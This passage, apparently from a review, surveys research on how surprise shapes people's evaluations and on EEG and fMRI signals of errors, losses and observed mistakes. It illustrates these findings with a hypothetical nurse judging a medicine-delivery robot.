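Suppose again that a nurse expects the robot to save her 5 minutes. If *d* is 0.5, surprise deducts half of the error from what a round is worth to her. A round that saves 8 minutes and one that saves 2 are both off by 3 minutes, so each loses 1.5, and they count as 6.5 and 0.5. With α at 0.5, her expectation rises to 5.75 after the good round or falls to 2.75 after the bad one. Without the deduction, it would have risen to 6.5 or fallen to 3.5.

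The same deduction makes people avoid gambles. Someone who repeatedly takes a gamble with an even chance of 40 cents or nothing is surprised every time. With *d* at 0.25, the value they learn to expect from the gamble settles at around 15 cents instead of 20, so a certain 20 cents looks better.

Sumiya and Katahira compared this model with three others. One was the same learning rule without the deduction, another let the satisfaction from a larger sum differ from its face value, and the third used different learning rates for good and bad surprises. The data came from two earlier experiments. In one, 16 people chose among slot machines, some with guaranteed payoffs and one with a risky payoff. In the other, 163 people each made 200 choices among four options that all paid €250 on average but varied by different amounts. The surprise model fitted both datasets best. The fitting procedure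 allowed *d* to be negative, which would have meant that surprise added value, but the estimates in the smaller dataset were clearly positive.

The good fit does not show that surprise felt bad. When an outcome is better than expected, *S* − *Q* equals (1 − *d*)(*r* − *Q*), and when it is worse, *S* − *Q* equals (1 + *d*)(*r* − *Q*). So the person learns less from good surprises and more from bad ones, nearly as in the rival model with two learning speeds. Someone could learn this way and still enjoy every unexpected win. Sumiya and Katahira inferred the values from people's choices, not from reports of how pleased they were.

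### Changing course after a win

People sometimes abandon an option just after it has done unusually well. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave 110 people one of four tasks, each with 100 choices between two buttons. In one task, the safe button always gave 0 points, while the risky button lost 1 point nine times in ten and won 10 points otherwise. After every choice, people saw the results of both buttons. They switched from the risky button to the safe one after 48 percent of the ordinary losses and 67 percent of the rare wins.

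If leaving an option meant disliking it, these people would have disliked winning more than losing. The deduction in Sumiya and Katahira's model cannot explain the result either, because for any *d* up to 1, people would value the risky button at least as highly after a win of 10 as after a loss of 1. People who had pressed the safe button were also more likely to try the risky one after seeing it pay 10 (31 percent) than after seeing it lose 1 (15 percent), which counts against the idea that people left because they thought a second rare win was unlikely to follow the first. In another task, where the risky button usually won 1 and occasionally lost 10, people who had played safe moved to it more often after seeing the large loss (58 percent) than after seeing the small win (48 percent). Surprise seems to make people reconsider what they were doing, whichever option they had chosen.

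Horowitz and Plonsky give no significance tests for these comparisons, and some tasks had as few as 25 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The pattern has appeared in earlier experiments, where researchers named it "surprise triggers change". The two language models in the study, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, did not show it. They mostly chose whichever option had just paid more, so a developer who used them in place of people would have missed this habit. If a nurse sends a porter on the next round after the robot finishes one in record time, her choice is poor evidence that the robot did something wrong.

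### Why unexpected wins please more

When researchers ask people how they feel about a result, surprise often makes good news better. Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997), in *Decision Affect Theory*, ran two experiments on emotional reactions to winning and losing money. Unexpected outcomes had more emotional impact than expected ones, and any given outcome pleased people less if the one they had missed was better. A simplified version of their theory expresses both findings:

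pleasure = u + (u − v)(1 − p)

In this formula, *u* is the value of what the person got, *v* is the value of what they could have got instead, and *p* is the probability they gave to the actual result. The formula implies that surprise makes a good result feel better and a bad result feel worse. Suppose a prize is worth 8 and missing it is worth nothing. Winning brings 12 units of pleasure if the chance of winning was one in two, and 15.2 if it was one in ten. Missing the prize brings −0.8 if the chance of winning was one in ten, and −7.2 if it was nine in ten.

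Sumiya and Katahira's model predicts the opposite for an unlikely win. With *d* at 0.5, the same prize counts as 6 when the chance of winning was one in two, but only 4.4 when it was one in ten. The two models need not conflict, because Sumiya and Katahira's describes how much people rely on a result in later choices, while the other describes how they feel about it.

The lottery results do not rule out an unpleasant first moment either. As Noordewier and van Dijk point out, people in such studies had time to make sense of the outcome before they reported their feelings, and a winning ticket needs little explanation. Noordewier suggests that the bodily arousal from surprise may linger and strengthen the joy that follows. If so, a slightly unpleasant start could be part of a more pleasant experience.

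Studies of music show in more detail when people enjoy surprise. In 2019, Vincent Cheung and colleagues played people chord sequences from pop songs without the melody or lyrics, and used a statistical model to estimate how surprising each chord was. Listeners enjoyed a surprising chord when the earlier chords had made them confident about what was coming, but preferred an unsurprising one when they were unsure what to expect. In another study that year, Benjamin Gold and colleagues found that listeners liked moderately predictable pieces better than very predictable or very unpredictable ones.

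Pleasure in music therefore does not rise steadily with surprise, even in a setting where surprise is easy to enjoy. The listeners knew they were hearing music, and an odd chord did them no harm and could make sense within a second, once they heard the next one. A nurse who is waiting to give a patient pain relief has more to lose from a surprise and may get no explanation for it.

### Who broke the expectation

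How people react to unexpected behavior also depends on who did it. Judee Burgoon, a communication scholar, began developing expectancy violations theory in the 1970s to explain how people react when others stand closer or farther away than usual. In her theory, breaking an expectation arouses people and draws their attention to the person responsible. They then interpret and evaluate the act. If its meaning is ambiguous, they rely more on how rewarding they find the other person, for example because that person is attractive, has high status or can help them. A hand on the shoulder may seem warm if they admire the colleague who put it there, but presumptuous if they dislike that colleague.

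Burgoon argued that an unexpected act can make a better impression than an expected one when the person doing it is well regarded, and a worse impression when the person is poorly regarded. She uses "expectation" to cover both what people predict and what they think is proper, so a violation may be unusual, improper or both.

In 2007, Wendy Berry Mendes and colleagues had people interact with partners who did not fit a stereotype, such as a Latino partner of high social status. Noordewier reports that people showed bodily signs of threat even when the surprise was favorable, and Topolinski and Strack add that people liked these partners less than ones who fitted the stereotype. These findings support the view that surprise is unpleasant at first. They are hard to reconcile with Burgoon's view, since high status should have made the partner more rewarding. But prejudice could also have shaped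 these reactions, so surprise may not account for all of the discomfort.

Burgoon's theory concerns people, but a robot's history could affect reactions in a similar way. Suppose one nurse saw the robot catch a dangerous mix-up last week, while another has repeatedly had to free it from elevator doors over the past month. When it stops without explanation, the first nurse may assume it has found a problem, while the second may assume it has broken down again. Their ratings of the stop could differ even if they were equally surprised and neither knew why it had stopped.

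### When surprise lowers an evaluation and when it amplifies one

Most of these findings are consistent with each other if the effect of surprise depends on whether people have made sense of the event when they react. Before they understand it, surprise can slightly lower their evaluation, or at least delay a good one. The evaluation may stay low if no explanation comes, or if the person needs a predictable helper more than an occasionally brilliant one. Once people understand the event and care about the result, surprise tends to make them respond more positively to a good result and more negatively to a bad one.

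If the robot stops and its screen stays blank, the nurse can rate only the interruption, and she may rate it below a routine handover. If the screen immediately shows the two names that don't match, and they turn out to belong to different patients, her relief may be stronger because she had expected nothing to be wrong. She could then rate the stop above a routine handover, although the robot stopped in the same way both times.

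## Do brain responses to bad results track how bad or how unexpected they are?

A nurse who is relieved that the robot stopped and a nurse who thinks it blundered may look much the same for the first second or two. Electrodes on the scalp can measure brain activity during that time to the millisecond, and the voltages they record change reliably when people make mistakes or lose money. If those voltages depended only on how bad a result was, they could distinguish displeasure from surprise when facial expressions can't. But in most experiments bad results are also unexpected, and researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether the voltages reflect how bad a result is or how unexpected it is.

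### Averaging many recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages on the scalp hundreds of times a second. The brain's response to a single event is usually a few microvolts (millionths of a volt), and blinks, muscle movements and unrelated brain activity easily obscure it. Researchers therefore repeat the same kind of event many times, align the recordings to the moment of the event, and average them. Unrelated activity raises the voltage in some recordings and lowers it in others, so most of it cancels out. Researchers call what remains an event-related potential.

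Averaging *n* recordings reduces the standard deviation of the unrelated activity from σ to σ/√*n*. Suppose σ is 10 microvolts and the response is 2 microvolts. In a single recording, the standard deviation is five times the size of the response, but in an average of 100 recordings it falls to 1 microvolt, half the size of the response.

When people hurry through a simple task and press the wrong button, the averaged voltage over the front and center of the scalp dips, reaching its lowest point about 80 to 100 milliseconds after the press. This dip is called the error-related negativity (ERN). *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (Holroyd and Coles, 2002) reviewed a decade of research on it. The dip is deeper when experimenters reward accuracy over speed, and it is deepest when people use both the wrong hand and the wrong finger.

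People often learn of a mistake only from feedback. In one experiment that Holroyd and Coles describe, people pressed a button when they thought a second had passed and then saw whether they had been close enough. Feedback that they had missed produced a similar dip about 250 milliseconds later. This dip is now usually called the feedback-related negativity (FRN). The P300 is a later positive swing, from about 300 milliseconds onward. Researchers often divide it into the P3a, toward the front of the head, and the P3b, toward the back.

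"Negativity" in these names refers to voltage, not feelings. A "more negative" response can be a positive voltage, as long as it is lower than the response to another event.

### Worse than expected, or just unexpected

Holroyd and Coles proposed that the ERN and the FRN are the same signal and that it marks results worse than expected. They built on recordings from monkeys' midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning. These neurons fire in bursts when a monkey receives an unexpected reward. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the reward, the neurons fire when the light appears rather than when the reward arrives. If the reward then does not come, their firing drops below its usual rate.

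In Holroyd and Coles's theory, a similar drop in dopamine in humans reaches the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Dopamine normally helps to suppress certain neurons there, so the drop makes them more active, and their activity produces the dip in voltage recorded at the scalp. The region then uses the dopamine signal to learn which of the brain's systems should control the next action. The dip comes as soon as a person could tell that things were going badly, which is at the button press if their finger slipped and at the feedback if they misjudged the length of a second.

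William Alexander and Joshua Brown proposed a rival account in 2011, the predicted response-outcome (PRO) model. In this model, the medial frontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, learns how likely each outcome of an action is. According to *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, the model compares these predictions with what happens and produces an error signal when they don't match, particularly when a predicted outcome fails to occur. It does this whether the predicted outcome was good or bad. In *A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction* (2014), Alexander and Brown extended the model to events that do not depend on the person's actions.

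Ordinary mistakes can't show which of these theories is right. For someone who gets nine answers in ten right, an error is both worse and less likely than a correct answer, so both theories predict a dip.

### When an expected loss does not arrive

The theories disagree about good surprises, and avoided losses provide a clear test. Suppose a person will lose 1 unit of money with probability *p*, so the expected result is −*p*. If the person loses the money, the signed prediction error is −1 − (−*p*), or −(1 − *p*). If not, the error is 0 − (−*p*), or +*p*. The unsigned errors are 1 − *p* and *p*.

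| Chance of loss | What happens | Signed error | Unsigned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Loss arrives | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 70% | No loss | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 30% | Loss arrives | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| 30% | No loss | +0.3 | 0.3 |

On Holroyd and Coles's theory, a loss should always produce a deeper dip than an avoided loss, because only the loss is worse than expected. If the dip follows the unsigned error, which is the size of the error whether the result was better or worse than expected, the less likely result should produce the deeper dip. A person who had a 70 percent chance of losing should then show the deeper dip after avoiding the loss. The same reasoning applies to pain. When a nurse braces for the robot's shrill alarm and it stays silent, the unsigned account predicts a dip, but Holroyd and Coles's theory does not.

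Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error*, ran this test with 15 people. On each of 600 trials, a pie chart showed the odds for one second, and then the result appeared. In half the trials people could win money or nothing, and in the other half they could lose money or nothing. The chance of a win or a loss was either 70 or 30 percent, and the sums ranged from 10 to 39 yuan. People didn't choose between gambles and only pressed a key to confirm which result they had seen.

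As intended, people rated unlikely results as more surprising than likely ones (5.85 versus 3.52 on a 10-point scale), with no reliable difference between good and bad results. The voltage between 200 and 320 milliseconds was also lower after unlikely results (0.57 microvolts) than after likely ones (1.82). In trials where people could win, it was 1.08 microvolts lower when they won nothing than when they won, which is consistent with both theories. But in trials where they could lose, it was 2.42 microvolts lower when they escaped the loss than when they suffered it, so a lower voltage did not indicate a worse result in those trials. Averaged over all the trials, the voltage was about 0.67 microvolts lower after good results than after bad ones.

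The result does not fit a pure surprise signal either. In the table, avoided and actual losses have the same average unsigned error, 0.5, so improbability alone cannot explain why avoided losses produced a lower voltage overall. Huang and Yu suggest that the FRN follows whether people got more or less of something than they expected, whether that was money won or money lost. On this account, getting nothing is less than expected whether people expected a win or a loss. The PRO model could explain the pattern in a similar way if the brain predicts wins and losses but does not treat "nothing" as an outcome to predict.

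Fifteen people is a small sample, and pressing a key while the result was on the screen may have affected the recordings, as Huang and Yu acknowledge. But the pattern had already appeared with pain. In 2013, Deborah Talmi and colleagues gave people a chance of money in one session and of a painful stimulus in another. By Huang and Yu's account, the voltage was lower when an expected outcome failed to arrive than when an unexpected one came, whether the outcome was money or pain. *Neural Mechanisms of Attentional Switching Between Pain and a Visual Illusion Task* likens the response to omitted pain to the response to losing money. Huang and Yu used money for both gains and losses partly because money and pain differ in many other ways.

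*Electrophysiological correlates of prediction formation* found a more negative brain response when feedback contradicted a prediction, whether the feedback concerned rewards or punishments. Huang and Yu also describe an experiment in which people judged whether their own answers were right before being told. Unexpected feedback produced a feedback-related negativity (FRN) whether it was "correct" or "incorrect".

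### Brain scans of good and bad surprises

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, is slower than EEG but much better at showing where activity occurs. *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2016) discusses an fMRI experiment by Ferdinand and Opitz (2014), in which people estimated a 2.5-second interval. The computer kept adjusting its standards so that about 20 percent of attempts earned positive feedback, 20 percent negative and 60 percent intermediate, which made positive and negative feedback equally rare. The anterior cingulate was more active after positive or negative feedback than after intermediate feedback, and it did not respond differently to positive and negative. The ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, was more active after positive feedback than after negative.

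Gu and colleagues then scanned people who faced a 25 or 75 percent chance of receiving money or a painful shock. Before each result, people pressed a button to say whether they expected it, so the researchers did not have to infer expectations from the odds. Activity in parts of the cingulate gyrus, the frontal lobe and the fusiform gyrus changed with prediction errors in the same direction for money and pain. A signed value signal would change in opposite directions for the two, and no region showed that pattern.

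These scans provide only limited support for the PRO model. The fusiform gyrus processes visual information and was much more active when money appeared than when it didn't, so some of its response may have been to what was on the screen. The model would predict a larger response to surprises in the anterior cingulate, but that region was more active after expected results. Failing to find a signed signal is also weak evidence that none exists, since fMRI can miss activity that is brief or confined to a small group of neurons.

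### Why good and bad still matter

*Brain potentials associated with expected and unexpected good and bad outcomes* (Hajcak, Holroyd and colleagues, 2005) tested Holroyd's own theory and found support for only half of it. The researchers analyzed recordings from 17 students who chose one of four doors, trying to find a 10-cent prize. Before each choice, the students saw how many of the doors had prizes behind them, which was one, two or three. The researchers subtracted the response to a win from the response to finding nothing, and used the largest negative difference as their measure of the FRN.

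If the prize is worth 1, finding nothing gives a signed error of −0.25 when the chance of winning was 25 percent and −0.75 when it was 75 percent. A win gives +0.25 when the chance was 75 percent and +0.75 when it was 25 percent. The gap between a failure and a win is therefore 0.5 when both are expected and 1.5 when both are unexpected. If the FRN were proportional to the signed error, it should have been three times as large for unexpected results as for expected ones, but at the front of the scalp it was 7.4 microvolts for unexpected results and 7.3 for expected ones.

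The students' P300 rose from about 16 microvolts after expected results to 19.5 after unexpected ones, for both wins and failures, which shows that they had noticed the odds. A second experiment with 12 people, in which the proportion of wins changed from one block of trials to the next, again found no effect of expectation on the FRN.

A large, steady difference between winning and finding nothing is hard to explain if only surprise matters. But the subtraction can hide an effect of surprise. If surprise lowers the voltage by 2 microvolts after both wins and failures, subtracting one from the other removes its effect. Hajcak and colleagues noticed that unexpected wins produced a slightly more negative voltage at about the time of the FRN. Their measure was designed to isolate the difference between good and bad results, so it could have missed an effect of surprise common to both.

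Larger collections of data favor a signed component. *Reward prediction error in the ERP following unconditioned aversive stimuli* (Stewardson and Sambrook, 2021) summarizes Sambrook and Goslin's 2015 analysis of original data from 27 studies. The FRN had the expected direction in every study, and bad results produced a voltage about 2.2 microvolts lower than good results on average. The size of the prediction error also affected this difference, mainly between 240 and 340 milliseconds. Hajcak and colleagues' two small experiments may have missed that effect, or, as they suggested, it may be noticeable only when a result is very unlikely.

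Stewardson and Sambrook then compared responses to the same electric shock in two settings. They adjusted small, medium and large shocks to each person's tolerance. In low-stakes trials people received either the small or the medium shock, and in high-stakes trials either the medium or the large one, with even odds. The medium shock was therefore the worse outcome when the stakes were low and the better one when they were high. People chose between two patterns and tried to work out which led to milder shocks, although their choices had no effect.

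In the 44 people who completed the experiment, the medium shock produced a lower voltage when it was the worse of the two possible outcomes than when it was the better. The difference lasted from 150 to 260 milliseconds and had the same direction and position on the scalp as the usual feedback-related negativity (FRN), but it peaked earlier. The shock was equally strong in both settings and had a one in two chance of occurring in each, so neither its strength nor its improbability can explain the difference.

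This result is hard to reconcile with Huang and Yu's. On their account, a medium shock at high stakes should have produced the lower voltage because it is milder than people might have feared, but it produced the higher one. This is possibly because Stewardson and Sambrook's participants were trying to learn which choice was better, while Huang and Yu's only watched and confirmed the results. According to Stewardson and Sambrook, the FRN is often weak or absent when people have nothing to do. Perhaps Huang and Yu recorded mainly a response to something missing, which a signal about success and failure would have obscured in a more active task.

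Stewardson and Sambrook do not consider their experiment conclusive, because a shock stronger than expected may attract more attention than one weaker than expected. The brain voltage could therefore have tracked importance rather than badness. To rule this out, researchers would need to vary a pleasant stimulus in the same way, but a sip of juice is difficult to time as precisely as a shock.

The FRN is probably a mixture of responses, and Stewardson and Sambrook raise the possibility that several overlap and push the voltage in the same direction. The proportions could then change with the task and with how researchers measure the dip, which would explain why competent researchers keep getting different results. *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* notes that some dopamine neurons follow signed errors and others unsigned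 ones, so dopamine does not settle the question either.

### Separating overlapping signals

Even if several responses overlap, researchers can sometimes estimate how much each contributes. A simple model of the voltage on a single trial is

voltage = b₀ + b₁ × surprise + b₂ × value + noise

where b₁ and b₂ are the changes in voltage that go with one more unit of surprise or value. The researcher looks for the numbers that best fit thousands of trials. This works only if surprise and value vary somewhat independently. If every bad result were surprising and every good one expected, many different pairs of numbers would fit equally well, and more data of the same kind would not help.

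In *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2021) created such variation by asking 40 people to predict their own mistakes. The participants tried to press a button after a set interval, which they had to learn by trial and error. After each press, they marked on a scale how early or late they thought they had been and how confident they were. They then saw the actual result.

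Suppose someone thinks she pressed 200 milliseconds early and learns that she was 200 milliseconds late. The result is as bad as she predicted, so its signed error is zero. But it is 400 milliseconds away from what she expected. If she had predicted a miss of only 50 milliseconds, the result would also have been worse than expected.

In nearly 10,000 recordings from this task, the FRN was larger when results were worse than people had predicted, much as Holroyd and Coles proposed. It did not reliably grow with the distance between the predicted and actual results. Nor did it reliably track the size of the mistake, because people who knew they had missed badly responded little when the feedback confirmed it. The P3a behaved like a measure of surprise. It grew with the distance between the predicted and actual results, and it was also larger when people had been confident in their prediction.

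Other researchers look for patterns across the whole scalp. *Spatiotemporal neural characterization of prediction error valence and surprise during reward learning* recorded EEG and fMRI together from 20 people learning which of three symbols paid off most often. A computer program found one weighting of the electrodes that best distinguished good results from bad ones, and another that best distinguished very surprising results from unsurprising ones.

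The signal for good or bad peaked 308 milliseconds after the result, on average, and the signal for surprise at 320. That gap was too small to be reliable, so timing alone could not distinguish the two signals. But they were largely uncorrelated from trial to trial. The good-or-bad signal was associated mostly with activity in brain regions involved in reward, and the surprise signal with activity in regions involved in attention.

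In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) also separated surprise from novelty. Twelve people clicked through a maze of ten images to reach a goal image, choosing one of four buttons at each image. On average, they needed 118 clicks to find the goal the first time. After they had reached it five times, the researchers secretly swapped two images. A familiar image could now turn up in the wrong place, which made it surprising but not novel. The researchers measured novelty by how rarely a person had seen an image, and surprise by how unlikely the image was to follow the previous image and click.

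In about 2,500 recordings from ten of these people, novelty, surprise and a measure that combined reward with reward prediction error each contributed separately to the voltage at around 300 milliseconds. Novelty's effect began earlier, at about 200 milliseconds. All three shifted the voltage in the same direction, so a high reading on a single trial could have come from a rarely seen image, a familiar image in the wrong place or the goal itself. The researchers could separate the three effects only because they knew what each person had seen and clicked before.

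The P300 seems to be a better guide to surprise than the FRN. Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff (2020), in *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals*, cite research in which the P300 tracked how improbable an event was more closely than how much it changed people's beliefs. In their own fMRI experiment, 29 people bet on whether the second of two cards from a deck of ten would be higher or lower than the first. If someone bets on "lower" and the first card is a 2, only one of the remaining nine cards can win. A win then carries about 3.2 bits of surprise, and so would an equally unlikely loss. They found that surprise was associated with activity in the insula and the striatum. In Ferdinand and Opitz's experiment, activity in part of the striatum distinguished good news from bad, so we can't tell whether a person was pleased or surprised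 just from which region was active.

### Errors and novelty share circuits

Mistakes are usually rare, which makes it hard to tell whether the brain is responding to the error itself or to its rarity. Jan Wessel and colleagues (2012) therefore presented unexpected new stimuli about as often as each person made mistakes. They statistically separated the EEG recordings into different sources and found that one source contributed both to the ERN and to a dip that followed the new stimuli. In a second experiment, with fMRI, errors and new stimuli both increased activity in the same part of the medial frontal cortex, including the area thought to produce the ERN.

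The novel stimuli were neither mistakes nor losses, so the overlap is hard to explain if this area responds only to results that are worse than expected. But the overlap does not show that the brain treats errors and novelty alike, because even a small region on a brain scan contains many neurons, which may respond to different things. Holroyd and Coles cite neurons in the monkey's anterior cingulate that responded when an expected reward was missing, and Huang and Yu cite others that responded more strongly to surprising rewards, large or small.

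These shared circuits may serve partly to interrupt what a person is doing. *Surprise disrupts cognition via a fronto-basal ganglia suppressive mechanism* describes 20 people who held strings of letters in memory until a tone sounded. They answered 77.9 percent of questions about the letters correctly after the usual tone and 71.4 percent after an unexpected sound. In EEG recordings, the unexpected sounds also produced activity from a source that is active when people stop a movement they have begun. A nurse who loses count of the tablets in her hand when the robot halts may be interrupted in the same way. Losing count would show that the stop disrupted her, but not whether she thought the robot should have stopped.

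### Reverse inference

Reverse inference means concluding from a brain response that a person was in a particular mental state. Huang and Yu point out that researchers studying social decisions have used it on the FRN, taking a more negative response to an unfair result as a sign that people valued the result more negatively. This inference is sound only if other mental states rarely produce the same response, but surprise, novelty and relief at an avoided loss can all produce it.

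The error could be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a nurse sees the robot stop 100 times. She thinks 10 of the stops are wrong, 40 merely surprise her, and the other 50 cause neither reaction. A detector finds a clear dip after 60 percent of the stops she thinks are wrong, 50 percent of those that only surprise her and 10 percent of the rest. That makes 6, 20 and 5 detections. Although the detector is most likely to respond to a stop she thinks is wrong, only 6 of the 31 detections, about one in five, come from such stops, because there are so few of them.

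If the nurse's FRN depends on her predictions, as it did in Frömer and colleagues' experiment, the detector would also miss faults she expects, such as the medicine left unattended every morning. Even a perfect measure of "worse than expected" would not measure disapproval. The students who found nothing behind a door had lost the chance of 10 cents, but there is no reason to think they felt wronged. Someone who profits from a rigged game gets a better result than expected and may still condemn the rigging. The FRN is only loosely linked even to ordinary displeasure, since Stewardson and Sambrook note that its size does not correlate well with how people say they feel.

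These findings are also hard to apply to the nurse because they come from averaging dozens or hundreds of trials, while she reacts to one stop on one afternoon. Engineers who train robots from brain signals have to work with single recordings, in which noise may be several times larger than the response. Averaging her responses to a hundred similar stops would reduce the noise, but she would come to expect the stops, so the average would mix her early surprise with her later indifference. The ERN and FRN may also be the wrong signals to look for, because she is watching a robot act rather than learning the result of her own action.

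## What does the brain register when people watch someone else make a mistake?

The nurse at the bedside was watching a robot act, as people usually do when they judge a machine, so findings about people's own errors and losses may not apply to her. Other people's mistakes are also usually unexpected as well as wrong, so a brain response to them could be a response to the surprise or to the error.

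When people see someone make a mistake, the voltage over the front and center of the scalp dips, usually 100 to 300 milliseconds after the action. The dip is smaller and usually later than the error-related negativity (ERN) that follows a person's own mistake. Many researchers call it the observer error-related negativity. Albrecht (2022), in *Modulators of the Processing of Own and Observed Actions*, calls it the observer mediofrontal negativity (oMN) because researchers had not settled what it responds to. The dip doesn't fit easily with Holroyd and Coles's theory that the signal helps people control their own actions, since a spectator has no action to correct.

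### Knots that unexpectedly came out right

To separate surprise from error, researchers need people who expect a mistake and then don't see one. Schiffer, Krause and Schubotz (2013), in *Surprisingly Correct*, give the example of Laurel and Hardy films, where viewers would be surprised if nothing went wrong. For their experiment, they filmed an actress tying 16 sailing, climbing and fishing knots. They chose knots because each is tied either correctly or incorrectly, which avoids disagreement about whether an everyday action was done badly. The actress made mistakes by repeating a step, skipping one or adding one that didn't belong, and she practiced the wrong versions as much as the right ones so that her mistakes looked natural.

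The participants first spent about ten hours learning the knots. They then watched 32 combinations of knot and rope color five times each and pressed a button whenever they saw a mistake. Each combination had the same outcome every time, so a bowline in red rope, for example, might always go wrong.

A separate group of 18 people showed that this training could create expectations. They watched clips that stopped half a second before the right and wrong versions diverged, and guessed whether a mistake was coming. Before the training they could not tell. Afterward, they tended to guess the version they had seen, although this tendency was weaker in those best at spotting mistakes.

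Fifteen other people went through the same training and then watched the knots in an fMRI scanner. Half of the combinations that had always gone right now went wrong, and half of those that had always gone wrong now went right. The rest stayed the same. The participants only had to answer questions about how many steps each knot had taken, not judge the knots.

Schiffer and colleagues focused on the medial frontal region that earlier studies had linked to watching errors. To avoid choosing a spot because it supported their idea, they located the most responsive point in 14 people, measured activity there in the fifteenth, and repeated this for each person. Mistakes produced more activity when they were unexpected than when they were expected (*t* = 3.46, significance threshold 1.76), and so did correct knots (*t* = 2.56, threshold 1.75). At a location taken from earlier studies of errors,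 both differences were smaller but still significant. Whether the knot was right or wrong made no reliable difference there (*t* = 0.23).

A correctly tied knot can therefore activate this region if people expected a mistake. This result is fragile. The researchers found no significant effect of surprise when they searched the whole brain and corrected for the number of places tested. They considered it unlikely that the effect of surprise depended on whether the knot was right or wrong, but their test for this only just missed significance (*p* = 0.0512), and 15 people are too few to exclude it. The people in the scanner were also better at spotting mistakes than the 18 who had made the guesses, so the training may have given them weaker expectations, which nobody measured directly.

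Right and wrong knots produced different activity elsewhere, including in parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, though at a lenient statistical threshold. The brain may well register that a knot is wrong, but in regions other than the one researchers had associated with errors.

The participants also kept their standards for a correct knot while learning to expect a mistake in the red bowline. In a test after the scan, they showed no sign of having become worse at telling right knots from wrong ones.

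### Watching a player who has been tricked

Other researchers have tried to change expectations by making mistakes more common, with conflicting results. Albrecht describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2015), in which the oMN distinguished mistakes from correct responses when each made up half of what people saw, but not when 80 percent of the responses were mistakes. A pure surprise signal should have shown no difference when mistakes and correct responses were equally common, and a deeper dip after correct responses when those were rare. Pezzetta and colleagues (2018) had people watch grasping movements in virtual reality that failed 70 percent of the time, and the failures still produced the larger response.

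These results could mean that the dip depends partly on whether an action is wrong. But people's expectations may not match the odds. Someone who has spent their life seeing people pick up cups successfully may still expect success after an hour of failures. In a 2007 experiment by Oliveira and colleagues, people also expected good feedback on their own performance more often than they received it.

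Kobza and Bellebaum (2013) avoided this problem by keeping the odds even and changing what the observers knew. Their participants watched a man play a shell game. A ball lay under one of two shells, the shells changed places several times, and the player pointed a joystick at the shell he thought hid the ball. The observers could see the ball throughout. In some trials it was secretly moved to the other shell, and the observers learned that the player would almost never notice. They should therefore have expected him to choose the empty shell. There was no real player, and the simulated choices were right half the time, whether or not the ball had been moved.

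| | Player points to the ball | Player points to the empty shell |
|---|---|---|
| **No trick** | Correct and expected | Wrong and unexpected |
| **Secret swap** | Correct but unexpected | Wrong but expected |

The dip was larger after wrong choices when there was no trick, but larger after correct choices when there had been a secret swap. In both cases the larger dip followed the unexpected choice, so it was not simply a response to wrong choices.

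This result could also mean that the observers were registering the player's error on his behalf, because every unexpected choice in this game is also a mistake from the player's point of view. For example, a player who has been tricked believes that the ball is under the shell that is now empty. If he points to the other shell, he finds the ball but has failed to do what he meant to do.

The same ambiguity could arise on the ward. Suppose the nurse knows that the medicine is the patient's and that the names differ because he has married. The robot can check only the names, so she expects it to stop. If a scanning fault makes it miss the mismatch and hand over the medicine, the patient gets the right dose, but the nurse is surprised and the robot has failed its check. A dip in her brain activity could reflect her surprise or her recognition of the failed check, even though she wanted this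 outcome.

### Testing the player's point of view

Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, tried to separate the two explanations by making the game harder. In half the trials, each swap of the shells took 255 milliseconds instead of 850, and observers were told that the player would often have to guess. This should have weakened their expectations about his choice. The researchers reasoned that a wrong choice would still be a mistake from the player's point of view, so if observers were registering his mistakes, the speed of the shells should make no difference.

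The 33 observers occasionally had to predict the player's choice. In the slow game, they expected him to find the ball about 35 percentage points less often when he had been tricked. In the fast game, the difference was only about 15 points. The faster pace therefore weakened their expectations, mainly in trials without a trick.

The researchers had predicted that observers' expectations would affect the brain recordings between 250 and 420 milliseconds after the choice, as in their earlier work, but they detected no such effect. After looking at the recordings, they saw a possible effect in an earlier dip, at about 160 milliseconds. In the slow game, this dip was larger after unexpected choices, but only in people who scored high on an empathy questionnaire. In the fast game, the pattern tended to reverse, with larger dips after choices that observers had said they expected.

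The difference between the fast and slow games counts against the idea that observers simply register the player's errors. But weaker expectations should have made the effect smaller, and instead it reversed. Albrecht and Bellebaum suggest that observers compared fast trials with slow ones, and so underestimated how often the player would do the expected thing in the fast game. They had not predicted this, and the observers' own answers did not show it. They also warn that the findings could be a false positive.

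One objection to the test is that a player who has lost track of the ball may have no firm belief about where it is, so neither choice is clearly a mistake from his point of view. An observer who was registering the player's errors might then also respond less in the fast game.

*Disentangling effects of expectancy, accuracy, and empathy* (Albrecht and Bellebaum, 2021), a larger follow-up, used the slow game again. According to Albrecht, the researchers added 55 men to the 50 women from an earlier study and analyzed data from 102 people after exclusions. Each person watched 420 choices and made 48 predictions. The researchers used those predictions to estimate how strongly each person expected each choice, allowing for expectations to change during the session.

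These estimates predicted the size of the dip on individual trials. The researchers then added whether the choice was correct, whether there had been a trick, and the observer's empathy score, but none of these improved the prediction. This is the best evidence from the shell game that whether a choice is correct has little effect on the dip once expectation is taken into account. The method resembles the single-trial models of surprise and value described earlier. The estimates were rough because each was based on only 24 predictions, either all with a trick or all without. The game also had only the slow version, so unexpected choices were again mistakes from the player's point of view.

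### What empathy contributes

*The role of trait empathy in the processing of observed actions* (Bellebaum, Ghio and colleagues, 2020) had given some support to the idea that observers share the player's error. The 50 women in that study watched the slow game, and only those with high empathy scores showed a larger dip after unexpected choices. This would be expected if people with more empathy feel another person's mistakes more keenly.

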